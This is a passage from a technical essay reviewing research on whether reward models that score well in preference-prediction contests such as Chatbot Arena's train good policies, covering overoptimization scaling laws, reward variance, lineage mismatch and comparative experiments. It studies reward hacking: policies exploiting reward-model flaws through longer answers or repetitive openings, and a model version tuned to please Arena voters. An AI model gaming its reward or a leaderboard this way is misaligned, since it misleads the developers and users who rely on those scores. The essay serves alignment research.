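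To measure the error, Zhu and colleagues compared two win rates. One is P, the rate that the Arena ratings imply for a chatbot against a reference chatbot. The other is Q, the rate that the reward model's scores imply. The mismatch is

|Q − P| / max(P, 1 − P).

If the ratings imply that a chatbot should win 40% of the time and the reward model implies 78%, the mismatch is 0.38 / 0.60, or about 0.63. For Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO against GPT-4o-mini, the mismatch ranged from 0.16 to 0.64 across the five reward models.

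CHARM corrects this by subtracting points from the overrated chatbot's scores until the two win rates match. Zhu and colleagues then relabeled up to 20,000 answer pairs with the adjusted scores and trained the reward model further. The reward model with the largest mismatch, from the Skywork series, improved from 68.7% to 73.9% on the chat questions of the RM-Bench benchmark. Extra training on the uncorrected labels raised it only to 68.9%. The reward model with the smallest mismatch barely improved.

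The correction assumes that Arena ratings are right, including any advantage from style. The reference chatbot, GPT-4o-mini, was among the chatbots that fell when LMSYS adjusted for length and formatting. A policy in training also has no Arena rating, so a developer must collect votes on its answers before calculating a correction for it.

A reward model may also favor answers from related models. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write answers to 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the trained copies against each other.

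The leakage score measures how much higher a student's win rate is when its own teacher judges than its average under both teachers. If a student wins 60% of the time with its own teacher judging and 40% with the other, its average is 50%, so its excess is 10 points, or 20% of the average. The score is the mean of the two students' percentage excesses.

| Pair of teachers | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
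|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the bias is widespread. But both large scores involve Gemini, and the same pattern would appear if only Gemini favored its own student models. In later tests, they found more bias when the teacher and judge were more closely related, and when more of the student's training data came from the teacher.

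These judges were language models following written instructions, while the contest entries had trained on human votes. That training should correct some favoritism toward chatbots whose answers people voted on. It offers less protection when an entry creates pseudo-labels for answers from other chatbots, as the fourth-place team's model did, because those answers have no human votes to correct a bias toward one chatbot's style. Even a small amount of biased data may matter. In experiments in *From Lists to Emojis*, less than 1% biased data gave a model a significant format bias.

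The first-place method has a similar weakness, because a large teacher that overrates the style of its own model family would pass that error on to the small model. A team could check for this by comparing each chatbot's predicted win rate with its actual win rate on held-out votes. Labels from a general-purpose language model might not help, because *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, 2025) reports that such judges prioritize style over factuality and safety.

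### The dispute over Arena's data

Singh and colleagues also argue that Arena's data comes disproportionately from a few large companies' models. Google's and OpenAI's models account for an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of it. A model from one of these two companies appeared in as many as 34% of Arena's comparisons in a single day, while no model from the smaller company Reka exceeded 3.3%. A predictor trained on Arena votes therefore learns disproportionately from answers by the large companies' chatbots.

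The researchers then tested how much a developer gains from Arena data. They fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. They had GPT-4o compare the models' answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
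|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper reports the increase from 23.5% to 49.9% as a 112% relative gain. Singh and colleagues see the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gain is specific to Arena.

*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by LMArena (now Arena), objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts and uses a language model as judge instead of human votes. The objection is correct, so the experiment doesn't show a 112% gain on Arena itself, although Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results closely track Arena's rankings. MMLU is also a weak comparison because it tests knowledge, not the quality of conversation. A better test would have asked people from outside Arena to compare the three models' answers.

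LMArena also says that open models make up 40.9% of its data, not 8.8%. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately from those that only publish their weights, and their figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure. LMArena confirms that it shows the best models more often and says this improves the experience for users. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Cohere competes on the leaderboard that LMArena runs.

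The experiment trained chatbots on Arena conversations and didn't involve a reward model, so it offers only indirect evidence about contest entries. But at least one company has built a chatbot to please voters. In April 2025, LMArena said the version of Llama 4 Maverick Meta entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). That version dropped in the rankings when Arena adjusted for style, tone and emoji.

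## Why a more accurate predictor can be a worse training target

Suppose a policy generates ten answers to a prompt and we know their true ranking. The answers form 45 pairs, so we can count how many pairs a predictor ranks correctly.

Predictor A orders nine of the ten answers correctly but gives the worst answer the highest score. It misorders the nine pairs that contain the worst answer and orders the other 36 correctly, so its ranking accuracy is 80%. Predictor B gives the best answer the highest score and orders the rest at random. It correctly orders all nine pairs that contain the best answer and about half of the other 36, or about 27 of 45 (60%). A contest scored on accuracy would rank A well above B, but best-of-10 sampling returns the worst answer with A and the best answer with B.

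A is still useful for gentler selection. Give the answers a quality from 1 (worst) to 10 (best), draw n of them at random, and keep the one with the highest score. The average quality of the answer we keep is:

| Answers drawn (n) | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 6.33 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 6.50 |
| 5 | 5.17 | 7.50 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

A is the better guide when there are two answers to choose from, but B is better when there are three or more. A's column also shows overoptimization on a small scale. As n increases, the chosen answer's score keeps rising, but the answer's quality soon peaks and then falls below that of an answer picked at random.

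### The formulas from 2022 and what later work changed

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the same pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of the policy's answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized against each smaller model and checked the results with the gold model.

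They measured how far optimization had moved the policy by

d = √D_KL(optimized policy ‖ starting policy).

For best-of-n, D_KL depends only on n and equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. So d is 0.44 for n = 2, 1.35 for n = 16 and 2.43 for n = 1,000. If R is the gain in average gold score over the starting policy, the results fitted these curves:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β · d)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β · ln d)

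α measures how much quality each unit of distance adds at first, and β measures how quickly the reward model's errors cancel that gain. Each method has its own α and β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, or about n = 150, and the gain is gone at d = 4. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). This curve doesn't hold very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

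Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it held up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More training data also helped, though they found no simple formula for its effect. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given distance and had an effect like stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

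These experiments used GPT-3 models, but later work has found the same basic pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, if win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

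The main addition concerns data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that, in a simplified model, the gain in true quality is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, σ is the standard deviation of true quality, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The √K part matches the early rise that Gao and colleagues saw. The other part means that raising K beyond roughly ln(pM) no longer helps and risks overoptimization. By this rule, the 33,000 extra votes that the fourth-place Arena team added to the official 55,000 would justify raising K by only about 0.47.

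Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on Arena prompts, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human voters. They trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score from best-of-n closely followed √(ln M), with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model, though ln M fitted that model nearly as well, with an R² of 0.990. They have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a policy.

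### Which errors cause the decline

Random errors alone would not make quality fall. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. If we pick an answer whose score is s points above average, its true quality is above average by

s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

When the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. Quality keeps rising, but more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model trained on, such as much longer ones.

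*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) also concludes that the errors must be related to true quality, and gives an example in which the errors average zero at every level of quality. True quality has a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but its errors on mediocre ones have a standard deviation of 2, so a score of 6 is far more likely to come from a mediocre answer with a large error than from an answer whose quality is 6. With extreme selection, the chosen answers are no better on average than unselected ones.

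So the type of error in a contest entry matters as well as the amount. Noise from careless clicks is less dangerous than voters' shared preference for fluent but wrong answers, because a policy can learn to produce those answers.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show mathematically why errors among the highest-scored answers matter most. They consider a policy that training has brought to the exact optimum for a KL penalty of weight λ. Let u be an answer's position in the reward model's ranking, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), and let q(u) be its position in the true ranking. The policy's average true quality is then

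∫ q(u) · e^(u/λ) du / ∫ e^(u/λ) du, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

The factor e^(u/λ) gives more weight to high-scored answers. The top tenth of the ranking has 15% of the total weight at λ = 1 and 63% at λ = 0.1, even though the policy at λ = 0.1 has moved only about as far as best-of-9 sampling would move it.

We can apply this to a large-scale version of predictor A that puts the worst tenth of all answers on top but otherwise keeps the correct order. Its ranking accuracy is 82%. Training at λ = 1 raises the average answer from the 50th percentile of true quality to the 53rd, but training at λ = 0.1 lowers it to the 37th. Zhang and colleagues also examined the opposite case, which resembles predictor B. When a reward model ranks the top 10% of answers correctly but misgrades the rest, training quickly approaches the best possible result as the allowed KL grows.

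The theory assumes that a reward model always gives equally good answers the same score. Real reward models don't always do this. For example, they may score the longer of two equally good answers higher.

### Reward variance

Even a reward model that makes no ranking errors can be a poor training target. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model must also give clearly different scores to the answers the policy produces. They measure this by the reward variance, which is the variance of the score r(x, y) across the policy's answers y to the same prompt x.

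Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely when its score is above the policy's average. If all the likely answers have nearly the same score, each update is tiny. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times as long. A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a policy this slowly, because the gaps between its scores can be arbitrarily small. They also proved that the same reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another, because the two policies produce different answers.

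To test this, they trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other chatbots' answers. A separate reward model supplied the "true" preferences. They made a sixth reward model by shrinking the gaps between the separate model's rewards without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
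|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Correct order, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate model with small gaps raised the true reward more slowly than training on the less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial model in the last row. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

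A preference contest measures the quantity in the last column. Of the five ordinary reward models, the one trained only on other models' answers would have won such a contest, but it was the worst at ranking the policy's own answers. An entry that relies on recognizing chatbots' styles could have the same weakness.

Accuracy still matters in longer training. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward levels off sooner and can then fall. Accurate models also reached a given true reward while changing the starting policy less. In best-of-n sampling, a perfectly accurate model is always optimal because only the order of the scores matters.

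### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Ranking accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, instead sort errors by what they do to the true reward during training. In the simplest version of their theory, training changes the policy's tendency to give answer y at a rate of

π(y) · (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the current probability of the answer, r(y) is its score, and V is the policy's average score. This leads to three kinds of error:

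- **Harmful:** A bad answer scores above the best one, so the policy learns to produce it. A bad answer that the policy often gives can also slow training if it merely scores above average.
- **Harmless:** The wrong score goes to an answer that the policy almost never gives, or the score is below V, so training doesn't reinforce the answer. The second case can still do harm if the answer is actually the best one.
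- **Helpful:** A mediocre answer scores too low, which keeps the policy from settling on it.

Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and every other answer has a reward of −1. The average reward, weighted by probability, is −0.80. Multiplying each answer's probability by how far its reward exceeds that average gives 0.01 × 1.80 = 0.018 for the best answer and 0.10 × 1.60 = 0.16 for the mediocre one, so training at first favors the mediocre answer nearly nine times as strongly. Shang and colleagues proved that a policy can get stuck near such an answer for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves directly toward the best one. The proof covers a single prompt, a simple type of policy and exact updates.

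They used this theory to define harm-aware accuracy. Ordinary accuracy counts a pair as correct if r(rejected) < r(preferred). Harm-aware accuracy requires only

r(rejected) < max{r(preferred), V}.

For instance, if the policy's average score is 2, a reward model loses no points for giving the rejected answer 1.0 and the preferred one 0.5, because both are below average and training would reinforce neither.

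Shang and colleagues trained each of four language models against 13 reward models. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They suggest that rankings contain too little information about how large the differences are. Test pairs from the *RewardBench 2* benchmark also predicted the results markedly worse than pairs from the training prompts.

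The formula also gives a perfect result to any reward model that scores every test answer below V, however badly the model orders those answers. A contest organizer would have to choose a policy in advance to calculate V, and a different policy might change the ranking.

### What a contest score averages away

Log loss and accuracy are averages, so they barely register the rare, badly overrated answers that training seeks out.

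Suppose an entry overrates one answer in 1,000, so about 0.2% of the test pairs contain such an answer. If the entry gives that answer a 90% chance of winning when the true chance is 10%, the extra log loss on those pairs is about 1.76 (ignoring ties), which adds only 0.0035 to the entry's overall score. Li's small demonstration model gained about as much by averaging its predictions over the two answer orders. A team could therefore improve its leaderboard score about as much by averaging as by fixing the flaw, but only the fix would stop a policy from exploiting it.

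The flaw may also not show up in the contest data. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple example in which RLHF produces fewer acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive in training. This can happen when a spurious feature correlates with quality only in the preference data.

Contest winners aren't necessarily worse training targets than lower-ranked entries, but we can't tell from the final ranking which entries have errors that training would exploit.

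### When better prediction should still help

There is a good argument that contest skill carries over when optimization is mild. In best-of-2, the chance of picking the better answer is exactly the predictor's ranking accuracy on pairs of the policy's answers, so an entry that is more accurate on those pairs picks the better answer more often.

For larger n, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a limit on the damage. Let ε² be the average squared difference between the reward model's score and the true reward, measured on the policy's own answers. Best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely as before, so the reward lost through scoring errors is at most of the order of

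√(n · ε²).

If ε is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, this is 0.10 for n = 4 and 0.50 for n = 100. Lowering the average error therefore gives a useful guarantee at small n and a weak one at large n. (Huang and colleagues also designed a more cautious sampling method whose guarantee does not get worse as n grows.)

A contest measures error on other chatbots' answers, so the guarantee also requires the policy's answers to resemble theirs. If the policy gives some answers up to c times as often as they appear in the contest data, the limit becomes √(c · n · ε²). With c = 25, the limit for n = 4 rises from 0.10 to 0.50. If the policy writes answers that never appear in the contest data, c is infinite and there is no guarantee.

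Gao and colleagues found some evidence that prediction skill helps even under stronger optimization. They suspected that two reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust, whatever their size or amount of training data, and their results at n = 1,000 weakly supported this. But their held-out pairs came from the policy itself and their reward models all used the same architecture, neither of which is true in a contest.

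Success in best-of-n doesn't guarantee success in PPO either. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models did about equally well in best-of-n, but the results from two of them quickly got worse during PPO.

Mild reinforcement learning may mean very little training. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed how much a reward model favored features such as headings and lists. Before training, they scored samples from the current policy with the old and new versions to forecast how each change would affect the gap between the reward model's score and a stronger judge's. Over the first 30 steps, the forecast and actual rankings of the changes had a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the actual ranking had reversed, although three real upgrades of the reward model kept their order.

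This forecast needs only answers from the policy and scores for those answers from both the reward models and a more trustworthy judge, so a developer could try it on several contest entries before paying for a training run. For a policy much newer than the chatbots in the 2024 contest, new human comparisons between the policy's own answers would probably be a better guide than the entries' final ranks.

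## Experiments that train language models against different reward models

The most direct way to test whether a good predictor makes a good training signal is to train copies of one policy against several reward models and compare the resulting policies. Several groups have done this, one of them with prompts and voters from Chatbot Arena, but none used a contest winner.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

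Frick, Li and colleagues, in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, wanted to know which offline tests predict how well a reward model will train a policy. They give the full procedure in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, 7,000 of which came from Arena.
2. Nine reward models each scored all 128,000 answers. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the "chosen" one, and an answer from a random place in the ranking became the "rejected" one.
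3. The researchers trained nine copies of Llama with DPO, one on each reward model's pairs.
4. For six days in September 2024, Arena visitors compared the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models without knowing which was which. They cast 12,190 votes.

A contest entry could have replaced any of the nine, since step 2 needs only a ranking of 16 answers. The voting began about five weeks after the first Arena contest's deadline.

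The researchers also tested each reward model offline. They measured how often it agreed with about 16,000 Arena votes, and how often it preferred a correct answer to a wrong one on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following.

| Reward model | Arena score of the trained policy | Accuracy on Arena votes | Accuracy on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 66.6% | 69% |
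| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 64.6% | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 62.1% | 60% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 59.1% | 64% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 60.6% | 61% |
| None (Llama before training) | 1178 | | |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 62.4% | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 56.6% | 56% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 61.0% | 63% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 59.3% | 61% |

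Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The 44-point gap between the best and worst policies means that voters would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. The unmodified 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 1228, so training with Athene-RM-70B closed about three quarters of the gap between the small and large Llamas. Four reward models produced no measurable improvement.

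Accuracy on individual Arena votes was the best predictor of these results. Across the nine reward models in the table, it correlates with the Arena score at 0.71, compared with 0.60 for accuracy on correctness. The correlation rose to as much as 0.80 when the researchers gave more weight to each reward model's weakest category of prompts. Frick and colleagues suspect that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

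Scores on RewardBench, an older and widely used benchmark, correlated negatively with the results for these reward models. Measures of how well a reward model ranks whole chatbots barely correlated with them at all. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for example, ranked 20 chatbots almost exactly as the voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but it had the lowest accuracy on individual votes, and the policy trained against it did not improve. This supports the earlier concern about entries that recognize strong chatbots instead of judging their answers.

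This is the best evidence that skill in a preference contest could carry over to training, but it is weaker than the correlation of 0.71 suggests. With nine reward models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, and the correlation falls to 0.28 without the two Athene models. Several of the researchers had helped build Athene. Blind voting should have kept that from influencing the votes, but the two related models may share advantages that have nothing to do with accuracy.

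Accuracy on Arena votes also partly measures a preference for longer answers. A rule that always chose the longer answer matched the votes 59.8% of the time, more often than three of the nine reward models. One of those three, OffsetBias, still produced the fourth-best policy. Nemotron had the weakest preference for length. When voters had chosen the shorter answer, Nemotron also scored it higher 62.65% of the time, compared with only 45.77% for InternLM2-7B-Reward. (On mathematics prompts the two were almost equal, at 61.6% and 61.5%.) Yet voters preferred the policy trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward. Voters' preference for long answers does not fully explain this, because adjusting for length and formatting barely changed the order of the policies, though it reduced the advantage of the Athene-RM-70B policy over the untrained Llama from 38 points to 32.

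The setting also favored accuracy on Arena votes. The votes in the offline test, the final judges and most of the training prompts came from the same website. In this form of DPO, the policy also generates all its answers before training starts, so it cannot search for new answers that the reward model overrates. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* warns that PPO may place different demands on a reward model.

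### The same reward models in best-of-n and PPO

Malik and colleagues tested both best-of-n and PPO, starting from the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. Their benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, measures how often a reward model picks the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, its scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the average quality of the answers that best-of-16 chose on seven tests.

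For PPO, they used 17 reward models and measured the trained policies on nine tests, on which the untrained policy averaged 54.1. The two averages in the table cover different tests, so only averages in the same column can be compared.

| Reward models | Number | *RewardBench 2* score | Best-of-16 average | PPO average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the policy's own lineage, with similar training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
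| The same, but with low benchmark scores | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| From the policy's own lineage, with different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

A very low score predicted a poor policy. Among the nine well-matched reward models, though, the score correlated at 0.72 with best-of-16 results and at −0.26 with PPO results, which all fell within a 1.2-point range. The reward model with the highest score overall, 72.9, performed best in best-of-16 but raised the PPO average by only 0.4 points.

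Malik and colleagues also measured how well the 17 reward models predicted the Arena votes that Frick and colleagues had collected. Five of the models had accuracies between 63.2% and 63.5%, so they would have nearly tied in a contest scored on accuracy. Two of the five came from the same lineage as the policy and led to average scores of 59.5 and 60.3 after PPO. The other three were built on Llama Instruct and led to averages of 54.5, 55.8 and 56.4.

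### Why a match with the policy matters

A mismatch in lineage is easy to create by accident. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same pretrained model, use the same tokenizer, and differ only in their post-training. But using a reward model built from one to train the other removed most of the benefit of PPO.

Malik and colleagues don't establish the cause. They found that reward models slightly favor answers from their own base model, which might contribute. The Llama-based reward models could rank the starting policy's answers, since they outperformed all the others in best-of-16, which used answers from that policy. The problem must therefore come either from the new answers the policy learns to write or from something that doesn't affect best-of-n, such as the size of the gaps between scores. Razin and colleagues' work on reward variance makes the second explanation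 plausible. A smaller KL penalty did not remove the problem.

The mismatch would probably be larger for a contest-winning reward model. The documented winners of the first Arena contest used Gemma-2-9B, which differs from Llama in both lineage and tokenizer. Malik and colleagues left out reward models with a different tokenizer because they are complicated to use in PPO, so their experiment doesn't show how much worse the results would be.

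They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than reusing the trained model itself. For the Arena contest, a developer would apply a winner's data, pseudo-labels and training settings to a model from the policy's own lineage, using prompts like those the policy will train on. This is feasible because some of the teams published their code. But a developer with a Llama policy might lose some accuracy, since the recipe won partly because it used Gemma.

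The PPO results may also look better than they would in practice. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint across several settings. If a policy improved and then got worse, the table shows only its peak. A developer without a trustworthy test of quality can't pick out that peak.

### Equal accuracy, different policies

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports two generative reward models that no benchmark could distinguish. Generative reward models are language models that write a comparison of two answers before choosing between them.

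| Test | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| *RewardBench 2* | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Arena votes | 65.2% | 65.1% |

The researchers used two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, in separate runs to train Qwen3-8B with PPO on Arena prompts. Another model had already written a reference answer to every prompt. The policy received a reward of +1 if the reward model preferred its answer to the reference and −1 if not, with an automatic −1 for answers much longer than the reference. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's scores on independent tests also improved with Qwen3-14B as the reward model, but they collapsed with RRM-32B.

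Lai and colleagues think the reason is how the two models reach their verdicts. They had Gemini 3 Pro write or assemble a reference explanation for each test pair and checked whether the reward model's explanation relied on the same points. For example, if one answer is better because it comforts an upset user, a reward model that prefers it for its bullet points has picked the right answer for the wrong reason. On the Arena votes, RRM-32B's explanations failed this check in 62.4% of the pairs it got right, and Qwen3-14B's failed in 36.9% of the pairs it got right.

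They then trained new reward models in two ways. One version received a reward for every correct verdict, while the other, R-Align, received it only if the explanation also passed the check.

| Reward model | Accuracy on Arena votes | Correct with matching reasons | Policy's average on eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 62.2% | 34.1% | 58.1 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts | 63.7% | 33.5% | 57.6 |
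| 8B, R-Align | 63.6% | 41.4% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no extra training | 65.2% | 41.1% | 59.1 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts | 65.7% | 35.6% | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 65.7% | 48.1% | 61.7 |

The untrained policy averaged 53.9. At both sizes, R-Align and the version trained on verdicts were within 0.1 points of each other in accuracy, but R-Align produced a policy that scored at least two points higher.

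Lai and colleagues report that, with RRM-32B included, accuracy on Arena votes correlated at only 0.22 with the policies' results, while the stricter measure in the third column correlated at 0.96. But the low figure is due in large part to the one collapse. Among the six reward models in the table, the correlations are 0.65 for accuracy and 0.92 for the stricter measure. So accuracy predicted results fairly well among related reward models but did not identify the one that failed.

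The result also depends on the choice of tests. Training the 8B reward model on verdicts lowered the policy's overall average by half a point compared with no extra training. Most of the decline was in areas such as competition mathematics, where the AIME 2025 score fell from 64.8 to 58.3. On Arena-Hard-v2, which is closer to what Arena voters reward, the score rose from 46.6 to 53.1, so a developer who cared only about chat would have considered the more accurate reward model an improvement.

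Some contest entries output only three probabilities, without reasons that can be checked. Developers could test indirectly whether such an entry relies on bad reasons, for instance by removing the headings and bullet points from an answer and seeing how much the prediction changes.

### More accuracy and a worse policy

In October 2026, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov reported a more systematic comparison, on short stories, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They took pairs of stories from Reddit and treated the one with more upvotes as better. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict which story had more upvotes, and it was right on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used this model as the "gold" evaluator, to label new pairs for training smaller reward models and later to judge the policies.

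The smaller reward models came in two types. One gave only a verdict and was trained directly on the labels. The other wrote out its reasoning before the verdict and was trained with reinforcement learning. The reasoning type was more accurate on held-out pairs at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, so it would have won a contest.

The researchers used both types to train policies with online DPO. In this method, unlike the DPO in the Arena experiment, the current policy writes new answers at every step and the reward model picks the better of two. In seven of eight comparisons, the less accurate type produced the policy with the higher peak rating. The average difference was 126 rating points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 67% on the usual Elo scale. Policies trained with the reasoning type also fell further after their peak, by an average of 130 points, compared with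 60 for the other type.

A second test tracked a single reasoning model during training. Its accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300. The 250-step version trained a better policy than the 300-step version, though it would have lost to it in a contest by a clear margin.

Large gains in reward model accuracy still led to higher policy peaks. Training raised the accuracy of reward models with 4 billion parameters from about 60% to more than 80%. With a trained verdict-only reward model, the policy peaked at 961 points, compared with 476 with an untrained reward model. The reversals occurred among reward models that were all fairly accurate and differed less in accuracy.

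The main result warrants caution because the gold evaluator gives verdicts without reasoning, so it may share biases with the reward models of the same type. Raychev and colleagues had a different, larger Qwen model compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, and it preferred the verdict-only policy's story in 42, close to chance. No people judged the stories. In one of the supposedly better policies, 94% of the outputs at the peak began with the same line, which human readers would surely have noticed.

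### Reward-model size and answer length

This study and one from NVIDIA both found that larger reward models trained better policies. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and used each to train the same policy, AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, by the same method. The policy trained with the largest reward model scored highest on ArenaHard after an adjustment for style. It also scored about 3 points higher on the AIME 2025 mathematics test than the policy trained with the smallest, but the choice of reward model changed coding scores by less than a point.

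The policy trained against the 7B reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with the 72B model. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores were generally better, but they did not reliably produce better ArenaHard results. The researchers concluded that a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more than its RewardBench score.

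Kaggle's hardware limit pushed contestants toward smaller models. The large teacher models behind Zhou's winning entry never appeared on the leaderboard, but they might make better reward models than the student that won. However, larger reward models don't always produce better policies. In the Arena experiment, the policy trained against the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron scored lowest, and InternLM2's 7B model did better than its 20B one.

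Developers also control answer length outside the reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a later system in which a 235-billion-parameter generative reward model compares every pair of answers to a prompt. Some of the prompts come from Arena. The developers adjust the model's scores for length and add a bonus for good, concise answers. A reward model that won a contest would presumably need similar corrections.

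### Results that favor accuracy

The strongest evidence that a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of training comes from tests that closely match what the developer wants. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, the policy Malik and colleagues also used. The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained policies' results, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%.

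*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) makes a similar claim for a benchmark that tests reward models on individual users' preferences. The benchmark's scores tracked the results of both best-of-n and PPO more closely than other benchmarks' scores did.

In both cases the researchers were promoting their own benchmark, so they had a reason to choose downstream tasks that suited it. Still, the cultural study is hard to reconcile with the idea that accuracy never matters in reinforcement learning. The relationship also held across reward models with different base models, so perhaps lineage matters less with GRPO or on cultural questions. But even an r² of 0.6 leaves 40% of the variation unexplained, so the most accurate reward model could still train a mediocre policy.

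### Where the experiments agree

| Experiment | Policy | Training method | Judge of the result | How well accuracy predicted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DPO on fixed answers | Arena voters | Fairly well on Arena votes; negatively on RewardBench |
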